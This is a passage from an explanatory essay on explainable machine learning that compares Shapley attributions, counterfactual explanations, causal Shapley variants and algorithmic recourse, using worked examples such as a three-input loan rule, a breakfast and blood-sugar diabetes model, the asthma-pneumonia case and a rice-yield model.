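|---|---|
| Job, savings, guarantor | Savings |
| Job, guarantor, savings | Guarantor |
| Savings, job, guarantor | Job |
| Savings, guarantor, job | Job |
| Guarantor, job, savings | Job |
| Guarantor, savings, job | Job |

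The job makes the difference in four orders out of six, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Savings and the guarantor get 1/6 each. Savings make the difference only in the order where they come after the job and before the guarantor. But if this applicant had no savings, she would still score 0.5 and get the loan. The 1/6 is correct as an average, but it would mislead an applicant who took it to mean that she needed her savings.

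A counterfactual explanation gives changes to the inputs that would reverse the decision. Losing her job would reverse it, and so would losing both her savings and her guarantor. Both changes are minimal in that every part is needed, but a search for the fewest changed inputs would report only the job loss. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, identify five fundamentally different types of counterfactual and prove that no single method can have certain combinations of desirable properties.

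A job and savings together guarantee approval whatever the value of the third input, and so do a job and a guarantor. Mothilal and colleagues use the rule to show that no single input is enough.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, treat the guaranteeing sets as answers to "Why?" and the reversing sets as answers to "Why not?" For an applicant x, they define them as follows:

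- A set S guarantees the decision if f(z) = f(x) for every z that matches x on all the inputs in S.
- A set R can reverse the decision if f(z) ≠ f(x) for some z that matches x on all the inputs outside R.

In both cases, they count only sets with no unnecessary members. They prove that every guaranteeing set shares at least one member with every reversing set. Here are the shared members for the loan:

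| | Reversing set: job | Reversing set: savings and guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteeing set: job and savings | Job | Savings |
| Guaranteeing set: job and guarantor | Job | Guarantor |

Every guaranteeing set shares at least one member with every reversing set. Otherwise, the bank could reverse the decision by changing only inputs outside the guaranteeing set, which is impossible because that set guarantees the decision. Conversely, if a set shares a member with every reversing set, the inputs outside it don't contain a reversing set, so changing them can't affect the decision. A complete list of either kind of set is therefore enough to work out the other. An incomplete list is less informative. An applicant who learns only that the bank would have refused her the loan if she had lost her job can conclude that every guaranteeing set includes her job, but not what else she needs.

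Ignatiev and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the loan rule. A decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It predicts "skips" for any long text. For a short text, it predicts "reads" if the thread is new, and if the thread is a follow-up, it predicts "reads" only if the user knows the author. They consider a short text in a new thread by a known author, and state that "short and new" is the only set that guarantees the prediction, but "short and known author" also guarantees it. By their theorem, if "short and new" were the only guaranteeing set, changing the thread to a follow-up would reverse the prediction, and it doesn't. The other set is easy to overlook because the tree doesn't check the author when a short text is in a new thread.

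### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

With realistic models, a few inputs rarely guarantee an output by themselves, so some researchers measure how close they come. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2024) define a factor's sufficiency as the share of cases with the factor that have the outcome, and its necessity as the share of cases with the outcome that have the factor. If all eight combinations in the loan example are equally common, the results for approval are:

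| Factor | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 3/4 | 1 |
| Savings | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Job and savings | 1 | 2/3 |

These numbers describe the whole group of applicants. Savings have a necessity of 2/3 because two of the three approved combinations include them, but the applicant with all three inputs didn't need her savings to be approved.

The results also depend on which cases go into the calculation. If everyone with a job owned a phone, owning a phone would have a necessity of 1 in the bank's records, even if the rule didn't use it. Treating the phone as a cause would be the same mistake as blaming Cheryl's bananas for her migraines. Varying the inputs independently, as in the table, avoids this mistake.

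Mothilal and colleagues compare attributions and counterfactuals on a rule with two inputs, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1:

approve if 0.45 × x₁ + 0.1 × x₂ ≥ 0.5

If both inputs are 1, the score is 0.55, and lowering either input to 0 reverses the decision. The two inputs are equally necessary in this sense, but the methods score them differently:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
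| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Counterfactuals (Wachter and colleagues' method) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Counterfactuals (DiCE, another program) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

SHAP's scores depend on the background data. If the background values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exact Shapley values for the input (1, 1) are 0.68 for x₁ and 0.29 for x₂, very close to the scores in the table. When x₂ is 1, approval requires x₁ to be at least 0.89, and few background values are that high. When x₁ is 1, x₂ only has to reach 0.5. With an all-zero baseline, each input would get 1/2.

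Both pairs of scores are correct. The counterfactual scores reflect whether changing an input can reverse the decision, while SHAP's also reflect how unusual the input's value is. Someone who takes a high SHAP value to mean that the input was necessary will often be mistaken. On real data sets, Mothilal and colleagues found that the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the problem grew with the number of features.

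### What "how" and "why" have meant

Researchers use "how" and "why" in several ways, so saying that attributions explain how and counterfactuals explain why does not settle the disagreement.

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, connects how-questions and why-questions to Pearl's levels of causal questions. Answering a how-question requires reasoning about interventions, because we have to work out which causes we could remove to prevent an event. Answering a why-question requires counterfactual reasoning, because we have to undo what happened and imagine an alternative. Miller counts "what if" questions as how-questions.

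Miller also argues that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened *instead of something else*, even if they don't mention the alternative. Philosophers call the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

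Karimi classifies attribution and methods that examine a model's internal mechanisms under "how", and counterfactuals under "why". Karimi treats "How can I change my loan rejection?" as a question about a decision and groups it with the why-questions, so a question's wording doesn't determine its category.

Pearl's levels don't separate the methods for the loan rule, because the rule involves no chance and the bank knows every input. "What happens if the bank sets the job field to 0?" is a question about an intervention, and "What would have happened to this applicant if her job field had been 0?" is a counterfactual question, but the answer to both is a refusal.

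Attributions also involve a foil, which comes from the baseline. Miller describes a type of why-question that compares two objects, such as why one applicant got a loan when another didn't. Changing the baseline changes the other applicant:

| Refused applicant used as the baseline | Job | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has none of the three | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Has savings and a guarantor but no job | 1 | 0 | 0 |
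| Has only a job | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three rows are explanations of the same approval. One attributes the approval entirely to the job, while another attributes none of it to the job because the two people being compared both have jobs, so having a job can't explain a difference between them.

Other researchers reserve "how" for the process inside a model. The bank could use any of three programs. The first adds up the score. The second checks for a job, then for savings, and looks for a guarantor only if there are no savings. The third looks up the decision in a list of all eight combinations. All three always make the same decisions, so they have the same reversing sets, the same guaranteeing sets and, for a given baseline, the same Shapley values. The guarantor's Shapley value is 1/6 even for the second program, which never reads this applicant's guarantor field.

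*Would this change your answer?* (2026) explicitly accepts this limit by defining an explanation as a claim about a model's behaviour that experiments with altered inputs can test, and excluding claims about the model's internal computation. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) likewise separates explanations that expose a model's mechanisms from those that make its output understandable, and argues that each kind needs its own standards.

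From here on, a how-question is about the process that turns an input into an output, and a why-question is about why a model gave one output rather than another. Attributions and counterfactuals both address why-questions, but neither shows how the model works.

### Whether the inputs cause the decision

According to Woodward, one variable causes another if intervening on the first changes the second. Buijsman lists Woodward's conditions for an intervention in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, and a bank easily meets them by overwriting one input field and running the program again. This is a good case for calling the explanations causal, a view that Buijsman and others have defended.

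The job clearly counts as a cause of the approval. Savings are harder to classify, because removing them changes the decision only if the guarantor is missing too. Woodward's definition of a direct cause lets us hold the other inputs at any values, so savings are a cause of the rule's decisions in general, even though this particular approval did not depend on them.

For particular events, Miller gives an informal version of a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. An actual cause is a set of facts without which the event would not have happened, and the set must contain nothing irrelevant. By this definition the approval has two causes. One is the job, and the other is the savings and guarantor together, so savings are part of a cause. These two causes are exactly the reversing sets. Without the ban on irrelevant facts, an applicant's job and shoe size together would also count as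 a cause, because changing both would reverse the decision.

A counterfactual with no unnecessary changes therefore always identifies a cause of the output. It may not identify all of them, as in the case of the 65-year-old whose bank could avoid mentioning age. A counterfactual explanation of the loan rule can omit race in the same way. Suppose x₂ records race instead of savings, with 1 for white and 0 for black, and the bank refuses a black applicant who has neither a job nor a guarantor. He would have got the loan if he had had a job and either had a guarantor or been white. If the bank's distance measure treats any change of race as very large, the search will always report the job and the guarantor.

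An attribution would do better here. His race has a Shapley value of −1/6 when measured from an applicant with all three inputs at 1, so it at least appears in the explanation. A complete list of reversing sets would also reveal it, but the number of sets to test roughly doubles with each extra input, as it does for Shapley values. The bank could put the list in a searchable database so that applicants don't have to read it all, but someone would still have to compute the list.

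### Whether the explanation is mathematical instead

Buijsman has since argued that machine learning models are mathematical objects and that explanations of their outputs are, strictly speaking, not causal. A computer running the loan program is a physical system with causes and effects, but the rule is the same on any computer or on paper, so we can explain why a score of 0.5 is enough without mentioning electric currents. The output still depends on the input, so counterfactuals such as "without a job, she would have been refused" remain true and useful.

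This view has an advantage with questions that aren't about a particular applicant. For example, no single input can guarantee approval, because the largest weight is 0.4 and the pass mark is 0.5. That explanation is complete without describing an intervention on anyone's data. Buijsman gives the example of a theorem that a risk score can't meet three common definitions of fairness at once, except in special cases. The theorem explains why developers keep running into the same trade-off, whatever data they use.

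The mathematical view has trouble with the direction of explanation. If the applicant's job field had been 0, the decision would have been a refusal. Equally, if the decision had been a refusal, the closest matching input would have had a 0 in the job field. The mathematics works in both directions, but nobody would say that the approval explains why she has a job. Buijsman answers that a program reads the inputs before it calculates the output, and that overwriting the output afterwards leaves the inputs unchanged. This is a reasonable answer, but Buijsman acknowledges that it relies on causation in the computers that run the program.

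A program's decisions can also differ from those of the written formula. Suppose the bank changes the weights to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 and the pass mark to 0.8. On paper, the new rule makes the same eight decisions as the old one. But in the arithmetic most computers use, 0.7 + 0.1 comes to 0.7999999999999999, so the program rejects applicants with a job and savings but no guarantor. For the applicant with all three, losing any one of them would now reverse the decision, and each has a Shapley value of 1/3. An explanation based on the written formula would be wrong about the decisions people receive.

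Buijsman could reply that the relevant mathematical function is the one the program specifies, including its rounding. That keeps the view defensible, but the bank may have to run the program to find out what the function is. For an applicant who wants to know what would have changed her result, both views lead to the same test.

### Why the rule has these weights

*Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* argues that accounts based on Woodward's theory aim to explain how an algorithm generates an output but fall short on why-questions. Here "how" covers anything the output depends on, not just the internal process.

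Under the loan rule, an applicant who knows every Shapley value and every reversing set can still ask why a job counts four times as much as savings. She can't find out by changing her inputs. Miller imagines a conversation about a program that labels a picture "spider" because the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, the answer is that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were spiders.

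"Why" can also mean "what for?", as Miller notes, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, whereas ball bearings are round because people designed them that way for a purpose. The applicant may want to know what the bank's staff hoped to achieve if they chose the weight of 0.4, or about the data if training produced it.

These are fair questions, but they are about the origin of the rule. "Why did I get the loan instead of a refusal?" is also a why-question, and the reversing sets answer it. Experiments can also help explain the origin if researchers change the training data instead of the applicant's data. Buijsman describes facial recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Developers traced the problem to training data of mostly light-skinned faces, and more representative data greatly reduced the gap. Woodward's approach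 works as well here as it does for single decisions. But it doesn't reveal the purpose of a rule, which people have to learn from whoever designed the rule.

### Causes and reasons

Graff (2025) raises a different objection in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. When a loan officer approves an application because the applicant has a steady job, the job is her reason because she sees it as counting in favour of the loan. The rule only multiplies the number in a field by 0.4. It would give the same result for the same number if the field recorded something irrelevant to the loan, such as whether the applicant owned a cat.

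Graff considers two kinds of theory about reasons. Under the first, a person's reasons are states that produce their behaviour. But nobody has shown how the states of an opaque model could amount to a view about what counts in favour of what. Under the second, giving someone's reasons means showing that their decision made sense from their own perspective, which requires concerns and beliefs that we can recognise. Graff argues that opaque models don't meet this requirement either, and warns that talking about a model's reasons could lead people to rely too much on the model.

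Schmidt and Baum argue that a person who acts on a system's recommendation can be responsible for the decision only if she has access to an explanation of the recommendation, and that explanations in terms of reasons are especially suitable. They focus on cases where the person and the system disagree. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends explanations that people can understand, even when these don't follow how a network computes its predictions.

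Suppose the officer wants to refuse an application that the program approves. She learns what caused the output when she hears that the job field contributed 2/3. The applicant's steady job may also be a good reason for her to change her mind, if people with steady jobs are more likely to repay. It can be her reason even if it was never the program's. This gives Schmidt and Baum much of what they want and is compatible with Graff's argument. But whether the job is a good reason depends on a fact about borrowers that the rule doesn't contain. If the field recorded cat ownership instead, the attribution would be the same, but the officer would have no reason to reconsider.

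Some researchers think this difference between people and software matters little, because human decisions are opaque too and we usually accept a simple reason from a person. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the comparison. When a loan officer gives the steady job as her reason, her colleagues can hold her to it. If she refuses the next applicant with the same job and finances, they can ask her to justify the difference. An attribution of 2/3 for one applicant doesn't commit the bank to anything about the next, although the bank could commit itself by publishing its rule and promising to follow it.

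## Breakfast and the diabetes test: reading an explanation of the model as a fact about the world

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes, even though the doctor said to skip it. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from the blood sugar reading and the size of the breakfast. For any given reading, the model predicts a lower risk the more the patient ate. An explanation that shows this is right about the model, but it isn't evidence that eating a bigger breakfast lowers the risk of diabetes.

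### The best predictor

In the example, the blood sugar reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, which averages 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. What people eat for this breakfast has nothing to do with whether they have diabetes, so the causal graph is

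C → G ← Y

The best possible predictor follows from probability theory. First subtract the part of the reading that doesn't depend on diabetes, leaving r = G − 85 − 0.4 × C. This remainder is centred on 0 for patients without diabetes and on 40 for patients with it. A particular value of r is more likely with diabetes than without it by a factor of

exp(−(r − 40)²/200) / exp(−r²/200) = exp(0.4r − 8)

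Before the test, the odds of diabetes are 0.15/0.85, and the logarithm of this is −1.73. Adding the two logarithms gives

log-odds of diabetes = 0.4r − 9.73 = 0.4 × G − 0.16 × C − 43.7

The weight on breakfast is negative. For patients with a reading of 125, it makes an enormous difference:

| Carbohydrate eaten | Typical reading without diabetes | Typical reading with diabetes | Predicted risk at a reading of 125 |
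|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 93 | 133 | 96% |
| 40 g | 101 | 141 | 47% |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 3% |
| 100 g | 125 | 165 | Below 0.01% |

After 100 grams of carbohydrate, 125 is an ordinary reading for a healthy person. After 20 grams, it is hard to explain without diabetes.

Both main kinds of explanation reflect the negative weight. With marginal filling, breakfast has a Shapley value of −0.16 × (100 − 60) = −6.4 in log-odds for the patient who ate 100 grams. For the patient who ate 20 grams, a correct counterfactual explanation is that the predicted risk would have been below 50% if the value in the breakfast field had been 40.

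### Ten more grams

Suppose the patient who ate 20 grams asks what difference 10 more grams would make. She could mean three things.

She may want to know what happens if someone types 30 instead of 20 into the breakfast field and leaves the reading at 125. The log-odds fall by 1.6, and the predicted risk drops from 96% to 81%.

She may want to know what the model would have predicted if she had really eaten 30 grams. Her reading would have been 4 points higher, at 129. The higher reading adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the log-odds and the bigger breakfast subtracts 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, so the prediction stays at 96%. On another morning the noise would be different, but on average a bigger breakfast still wouldn't change the log-odds.

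Or she may want to know whether eating more would have made her less likely to have diabetes. It would not, because the graph has no arrow from C to Y:

P(Y = 1 ∣ do(C = 30)) = P(Y = 1 ∣ do(C = 20)) = 0.15

The Shapley value and the counterfactual explanation are answers to only the first of these questions, but a reader who takes them as dietary advice is treating them as answers to the third.

### Why breakfast belongs in the model

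Deleting breakfast (C) from the model because of its negative weight would be a mistake, because C corrects the blood sugar reading (G). Without C, a doctor can't tell whether a high reading comes from diabetes or from breakfast. Among 1,000 patients, 150 of whom have diabetes, the best predictor that uses only G misses about 32 cases and raises about 18 false alarms if it predicts diabetes whenever the risk is above 50%. Including breakfast reduces these to about 9 missed cases and about 6 false alarms.

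Statisticians call a variable like C a suppressor because it improves a prediction by removing noise from another variable. Across all patients, breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, but among patients with a reading of 125, those who ate little mostly have diabetes and those who ate a lot mostly don't. This link comes from conditioning on a common effect, which means looking only at cases where something that both variables influence, here the reading, has a particular value. A common effect is also called a collider, because two arrows meet at it in a causal diagram.

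Cheryl's potassium deficiency caused both her banana eating and her migraines, so controlling for it removed the link between the two. But controlling for the blood sugar reading creates a link between breakfast and diabetes. Adding variables to an analysis therefore doesn't always give a more accurate picture of the causes, and we can't tell from the data table alone which variables are safe to add.

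Conditioning on a common effect can even reverse the apparent effect of a real risk factor. In a second simulated example, Martin and Haufe predict diabetes from body mass index (BMI), current blood sugar and average blood sugar. A high BMI goes with more diabetes in their data, but its Shapley values make it appear to lower the risk. BMI and diabetes both raise blood sugar, so a high BMI partly explains a high reading and makes diabetes a less likely cause.

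One way to avoid the problem is to measure how well each feature predicts the disease by itself. Breakfast would then score zero. But this method misses features that matter only in combination. If a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recalls that neural networks were the most accurate. But a system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

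*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the researchers took this rule to doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals probably admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues state that this care was so effective that asthma patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

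The graph here differs from the breakfast graph. Asthma led to intensive care, which prevented deaths, so asthma patients did have a lower risk under the hospitals' existing practice. The danger came from using the prediction to change that practice. Suppose intensive care cuts an asthma patient's risk of death from 25% to 8%, and other patients have a risk of 11%. A model trained on the hospital's records would predict an 8% risk for an asthma patient. If the hospital relied on that prediction, it would send her home, where her risk is 25%.

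The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem but could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a new model on records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus terms for ten pairs of them, and anyone can look at the curves. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these two conditions received earlier or more intensive care too.

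These patterns can't come from an unfaithful explanation, because the curves are the model. Reading a curve as the effect of a disease would still be a mistake. Caruana and colleagues warn that readable models make this tempting, and point out that retraining the model with other features added or removed would change some curves. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) likewise argues that readable models, like post hoc explanations, show only how a model uses correlations.

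The model's readability made the problem easy to find and change. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* suggests deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for editing such models and uses it to remove the effect of asthma. This is safer than letting asthma lower the predicted risk, but probably still too optimistic, because asthma patients who don't go to hospital have a much higher risk than others. The records include too few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment to estimate the correct number.

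Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive, and the model's low risk estimate for asthma patients is correct for that purpose.

### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Several researchers have tried to prevent such misreadings by building a causal graph into Shapley values. Their methods give very different results for the patient who ate 20 grams and had a reading of 125. Her predicted risk is about 81 percentage points above the average of 15%, and the methods divide this difference as follows:

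| Method | Breakfast | Blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal filling | +49 | +32 |
| Conditional filling | +44 | +36 |
| Causal Shapley values | +37 | +44 |
| Causal Shapley values, causes always first | 0 | +81 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +36 |

The first two methods use no graph. *Causal Shapley Values* sets the known features by an intervention in the world and lets the others respond:

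v(S) = E[f(X) ∣ do(X_S = x_S)]

Causal Shapley values work well when the features influence one another and the question is how those influences reach the output. Heskes and colleagues, who devised the method, trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October with a day in December 2012. Both days were about 13 °C, and the model predicted roughly 6,200 rentals for each. Marginal filling explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave credit to the season, because the season affects the temperature, so the explanations reflected that 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

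In the diabetes example, breakfast still gets 37 points. If breakfast comes first in the order, the blood sugar reading changes with it and the average prediction stays at 15%, so breakfast gets 0 points. If the reading comes first, it stays at 125 when breakfast is set to 20 grams, and the prediction rises by 73 points. The average, about 37, combines the answers to two of the patient's questions, one about what she ate and one about what someone typed. Martin and Haufe object that this value makes breakfast look relevant to diabetes.

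Counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects gives breakfast zero. But an arrow between two features can then change the results even if neither feature influences the other. For the lamp with two switches, each switch normally has a Shapley value of 1/4 when the lamp is on. If an arrow places the first switch before the second, the values become 0 and 1/2 respectively, even though the switches don't influence each other.

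The do-Shapley method measures the features' effects on the disease instead of on the model's output. It gives both features a score of zero because neither breakfast nor a blood sugar reading causes diabetes. This is correct, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know what the test showed.

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley for such cases. It sets the other features from outside, but only observes the feature whose importance it measures:

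E[Y ∣ X_j, do(S)] − E[Y ∣ do(S)]

Setting the blood sugar reading from outside removes both arrows into it, so breakfast gives no information about diabetes and is assigned zero points. The reading keeps its 36 points because it is evidence of diabetes, although it doesn't cause diabetes. As a result, the values no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. In the table, 45 of the 81 points are assigned to neither feature.

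*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes Shapley values based on counterfactuals, the third level of Pearl's hierarchy. Under its requirements, a variable gets an attribution of 0 if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation consistent with the known facts. The researchers tested this on pictures of handwritten digits whose colour was related to the digit. The digit zero was always white, so changing the hue could not affect it. A method based on interventions still gave the hue credit for pictures of zeros, because it averaged over other digits. The counterfactual values came as ranges, and for pictures of zeros the range always included 0.

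To use these values in the breakfast case, someone still has to decide whether the explanation is about the patient or the model. Breakfast gets zero if the outcome is the disease, but a nonzero value if the outcome is the model's prediction, because the prediction responds to the breakfast field when the reading stays the same.

The methods also differ in how much they assume. The method of Heskes and colleagues requires only a rough causal order of the features, but when features have no order among them, someone must specify whether they influence one another or share a cause. Martin and Haufe's method requires the full graph, including the target, and assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the others. Lee and colleagues define their values using a complete causal model, which they say data can almost never identify, so they calculated ranges in the experiment.

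### Learning the graph from data

If nobody knows the graph, an algorithm may recover part of it. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the PC algorithm, which tests which variables are independent of one another, both overall and after taking other variables into account. The breakfast graph suits this approach because breakfast and diabetes are independent overall but related among patients with the same reading, and if there are no hidden variables, only C → G ← Y produces this pattern. Cheryl's graph is harder to recover because a deficiency that causes both bananas and migraines produces the same independences as a chain in which bananas cause the deficiency and the deficiency causes migraines.

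Ng and colleagues tested their method, Causal SHAP, on simulated data in which smoking and stress cause lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee. Two standard versions of SHAP gave coffee values of about 1.8 and 2.0, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. Its algorithm had recovered the correct causal graph, but the algorithm requires that there be no hidden causes, and the simulation had none. Martin and Haufe also recovered graphs from data in a test of 3,000 simulated systems. They used a different algorithm, which needs a particular kind of noise, and they had put that noise into the simulations.

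The evidence from real patients is weaker. Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it separated sick from healthy people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Causal SHAP scored 0.859 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.627 for colorectal cancer. The best of the other methods scored 0.859 and 0.626, and results varied by about 0.02 between runs. The test therefore shows no clear advantage for Causal SHAP, and it doesn't measure whether the graphs were right.

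Causal SHAP can also be wrong about the model. It multiplies each feature's value by a measure of that feature's effect on the disease in the graph. Coffee therefore gets zero even if the model relies on coffee alone, and the other features receive the credit. A doctor looking for causes of cancer might welcome this, but an inspector checking whether the model uses coffee would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

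### Does every explanation need a causal model of the world?

Karimi argues that the true causal model is sufficient and necessary for explanation. The proof that it is sufficient assumes that the graph has no loops and no unmeasured common causes. Someone with the complete model can calculate the result of any observation, intervention or counterfactual, and can therefore answer all six questions on Karimi's list.

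The proof of necessity assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two causal models. A wrong model must then lead to a wrong answer to at least one of the questions, but it needn't be the one someone asked. Suppose a doctor believes that the noise in the blood sugar test has a standard deviation of 12 instead of 10. Her causal model is false and she will calculate slightly wrong risks, but she can still correctly tell the patient that breakfast didn't affect her diabetes.

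Karimi presents the true causal model as an ideal to approach. Researchers rarely have it, just as they rarely have the best possible classifier. Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for finding patterns or biases, but thinks even an imperfect causal model is better when reliability matters.

It also matters which system we are explaining. For claims about the model, that system is the program, which is why Janzing and colleagues could defend marginal filling without a graph of the world. We can establish that a higher number in the breakfast field lowers the predicted risk without knowing how food affects blood sugar. A wrong graph would only make the answer worse, as the coffee example shows.

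Claims about the world need causal assumptions, and Sarpong and Commey think these assumptions hold even less often than researchers state them. Zapata Gonzalez concedes that nobody can confirm in practice that a causal graph is exactly right, but recommends drawing one anyway because it exposes assumptions that people would otherwise make without noticing. That is a good reason to draw the graph, but drawing it doesn't make the resulting numbers correct.

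People may need only a small part of the causal graph. The doctors who explained the asthma rule knew that hospitals treated asthma patients more intensively, though they had no causal model of pneumonia. None of the 46 features in the later study recorded this difference in treatment.

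## A refused loan: acting on a counterfactual explanation

A refused applicant may want to know why the bank refused her, or what she can do to get the loan next time. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) separates these two questions. The second is about recourse, an action a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. A counterfactual explanation may not answer the second question, even though it seems to answer both, because changing one feature in the real world often changes others, and the bank may have a new model by the time she reapplies.

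### The raise she needs

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that grants a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, so she scores 200,000 and the bank refuses her. To get the loan, she needs a salary of $100,000 with the same savings, or savings of $30,000 with the same salary. A search for the smallest change, like the one Wachter and colleagues used for law students, treats the inputs as independent in this way.

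Now suppose that people like her save 30% of their salary:

savings = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects a person's savings, such as an inheritance. Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of a raise in three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer her U. 30% of $75,000 is $22,500 and she has $25,000, so her U is $2,500.
2. Set her salary to a new value, say $85,000.
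3. Recompute her savings with the same U: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

Her new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, exactly enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds 1 point directly and 1.5 points through her savings, so she needs a raise of $10,000 instead of $25,000. As with causal Shapley values, the calculation sets one feature and lets the others change in response. The first step tailors the answer to her, since someone with the same salary but less in savings would have a lower U and need a bigger raise.

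The result also depends on how she increases her savings. If her family gives her money, she can still save 30% of her salary and add the gift. A raise of $5,000 and a gift of $2,500 would then get her the loan, because the raise brings in another $1,500 of savings. A calculation that fixed her savings at $27,500 would leave out that $1,500 and wrongly predict a refusal.

Some features can change only indirectly. An applicant can't set her credit score, but it may rise when her salary does. Her race can't change at all. A search that just forbids changes to certain inputs treats credit score and race alike.

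Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on German credit data, using causal equations they fitted by linear regression. One 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938. The ordinary method's advice was to wait six years, while the causal method's was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period from 24 months to 22. For 50 refused people, the ordinary advice required 39% more effort on average than the causal advice with one type of model and 65% more with another. The causal advice could not have required more effort, because the causal method searches for the action that takes the least effort under those same equations. The size of the difference is informative only if the equations are right.

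### A higher rice field

In the salary example, an applicant who ignores the causal link works harder than necessary but still gets the loan. In other cases the advice fails. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers choosing where to plant rice, in a region where each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1 °C. Suppose a model predicts the yield in tonnes per hectare as

yield = 1 + 0.002 × altitude + 0.2 × temperature

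The predicted yield is 6.2 at 100 metres and 25 °C, and the farmers want 6.6. A correct counterfactual explanation is that the prediction would be 6.6 at 300 metres and 25 °C. But a field at 300 metres is 2 °C cooler, so the prediction there is still 1 + 0.6 + 4.6 = 6.2. The farmers could keep the temperature at 25 °C with a greenhouse, but the explanation doesn't include that expense.

Karimi and colleagues prove that advice taken directly from a counterfactual explanation is certain to work only if the features it changes don't affect any others.

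### Accepted but no better qualified

The calculations so far aim only at acceptance. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance from improvement, which is a change in the outcome the model is supposed to predict. For a loan applicant, improvement means becoming more likely to repay.

They give the example of a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Vaccination prevents infection, and infection causes symptoms. The model admits anyone without symptoms, so the easiest advice for a coughing visitor to follow is to take cough drops. About 95% of visitors with symptoms are infected, and cough drops don't cure them. If these visitors follow the advice, the model's accuracy on them falls from about 95% to about 5%.

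Karimi and colleagues' method gives the same bad advice. It accounts for how the features affect one another, but it still targets the model's output. König and colleagues instead search for actions that change the outcome itself, which limits the search to the outcome's causes. They compared the methods in a simulation where an employer uses programmers' experience, education and three measures of activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to predict whether they have senior-level skills.

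| Method | Became qualified | Accepted | Accepted by another model trained on the same data | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

The first two methods produced advice to improve GitHub profiles, for example by adding commits (saved changes to code). The third produced advice to get a degree or more experience. The hundredfold difference in effort reflects the researchers' own scoring, in which one more level of education counts as 50,000 times as much effort as one more commit.

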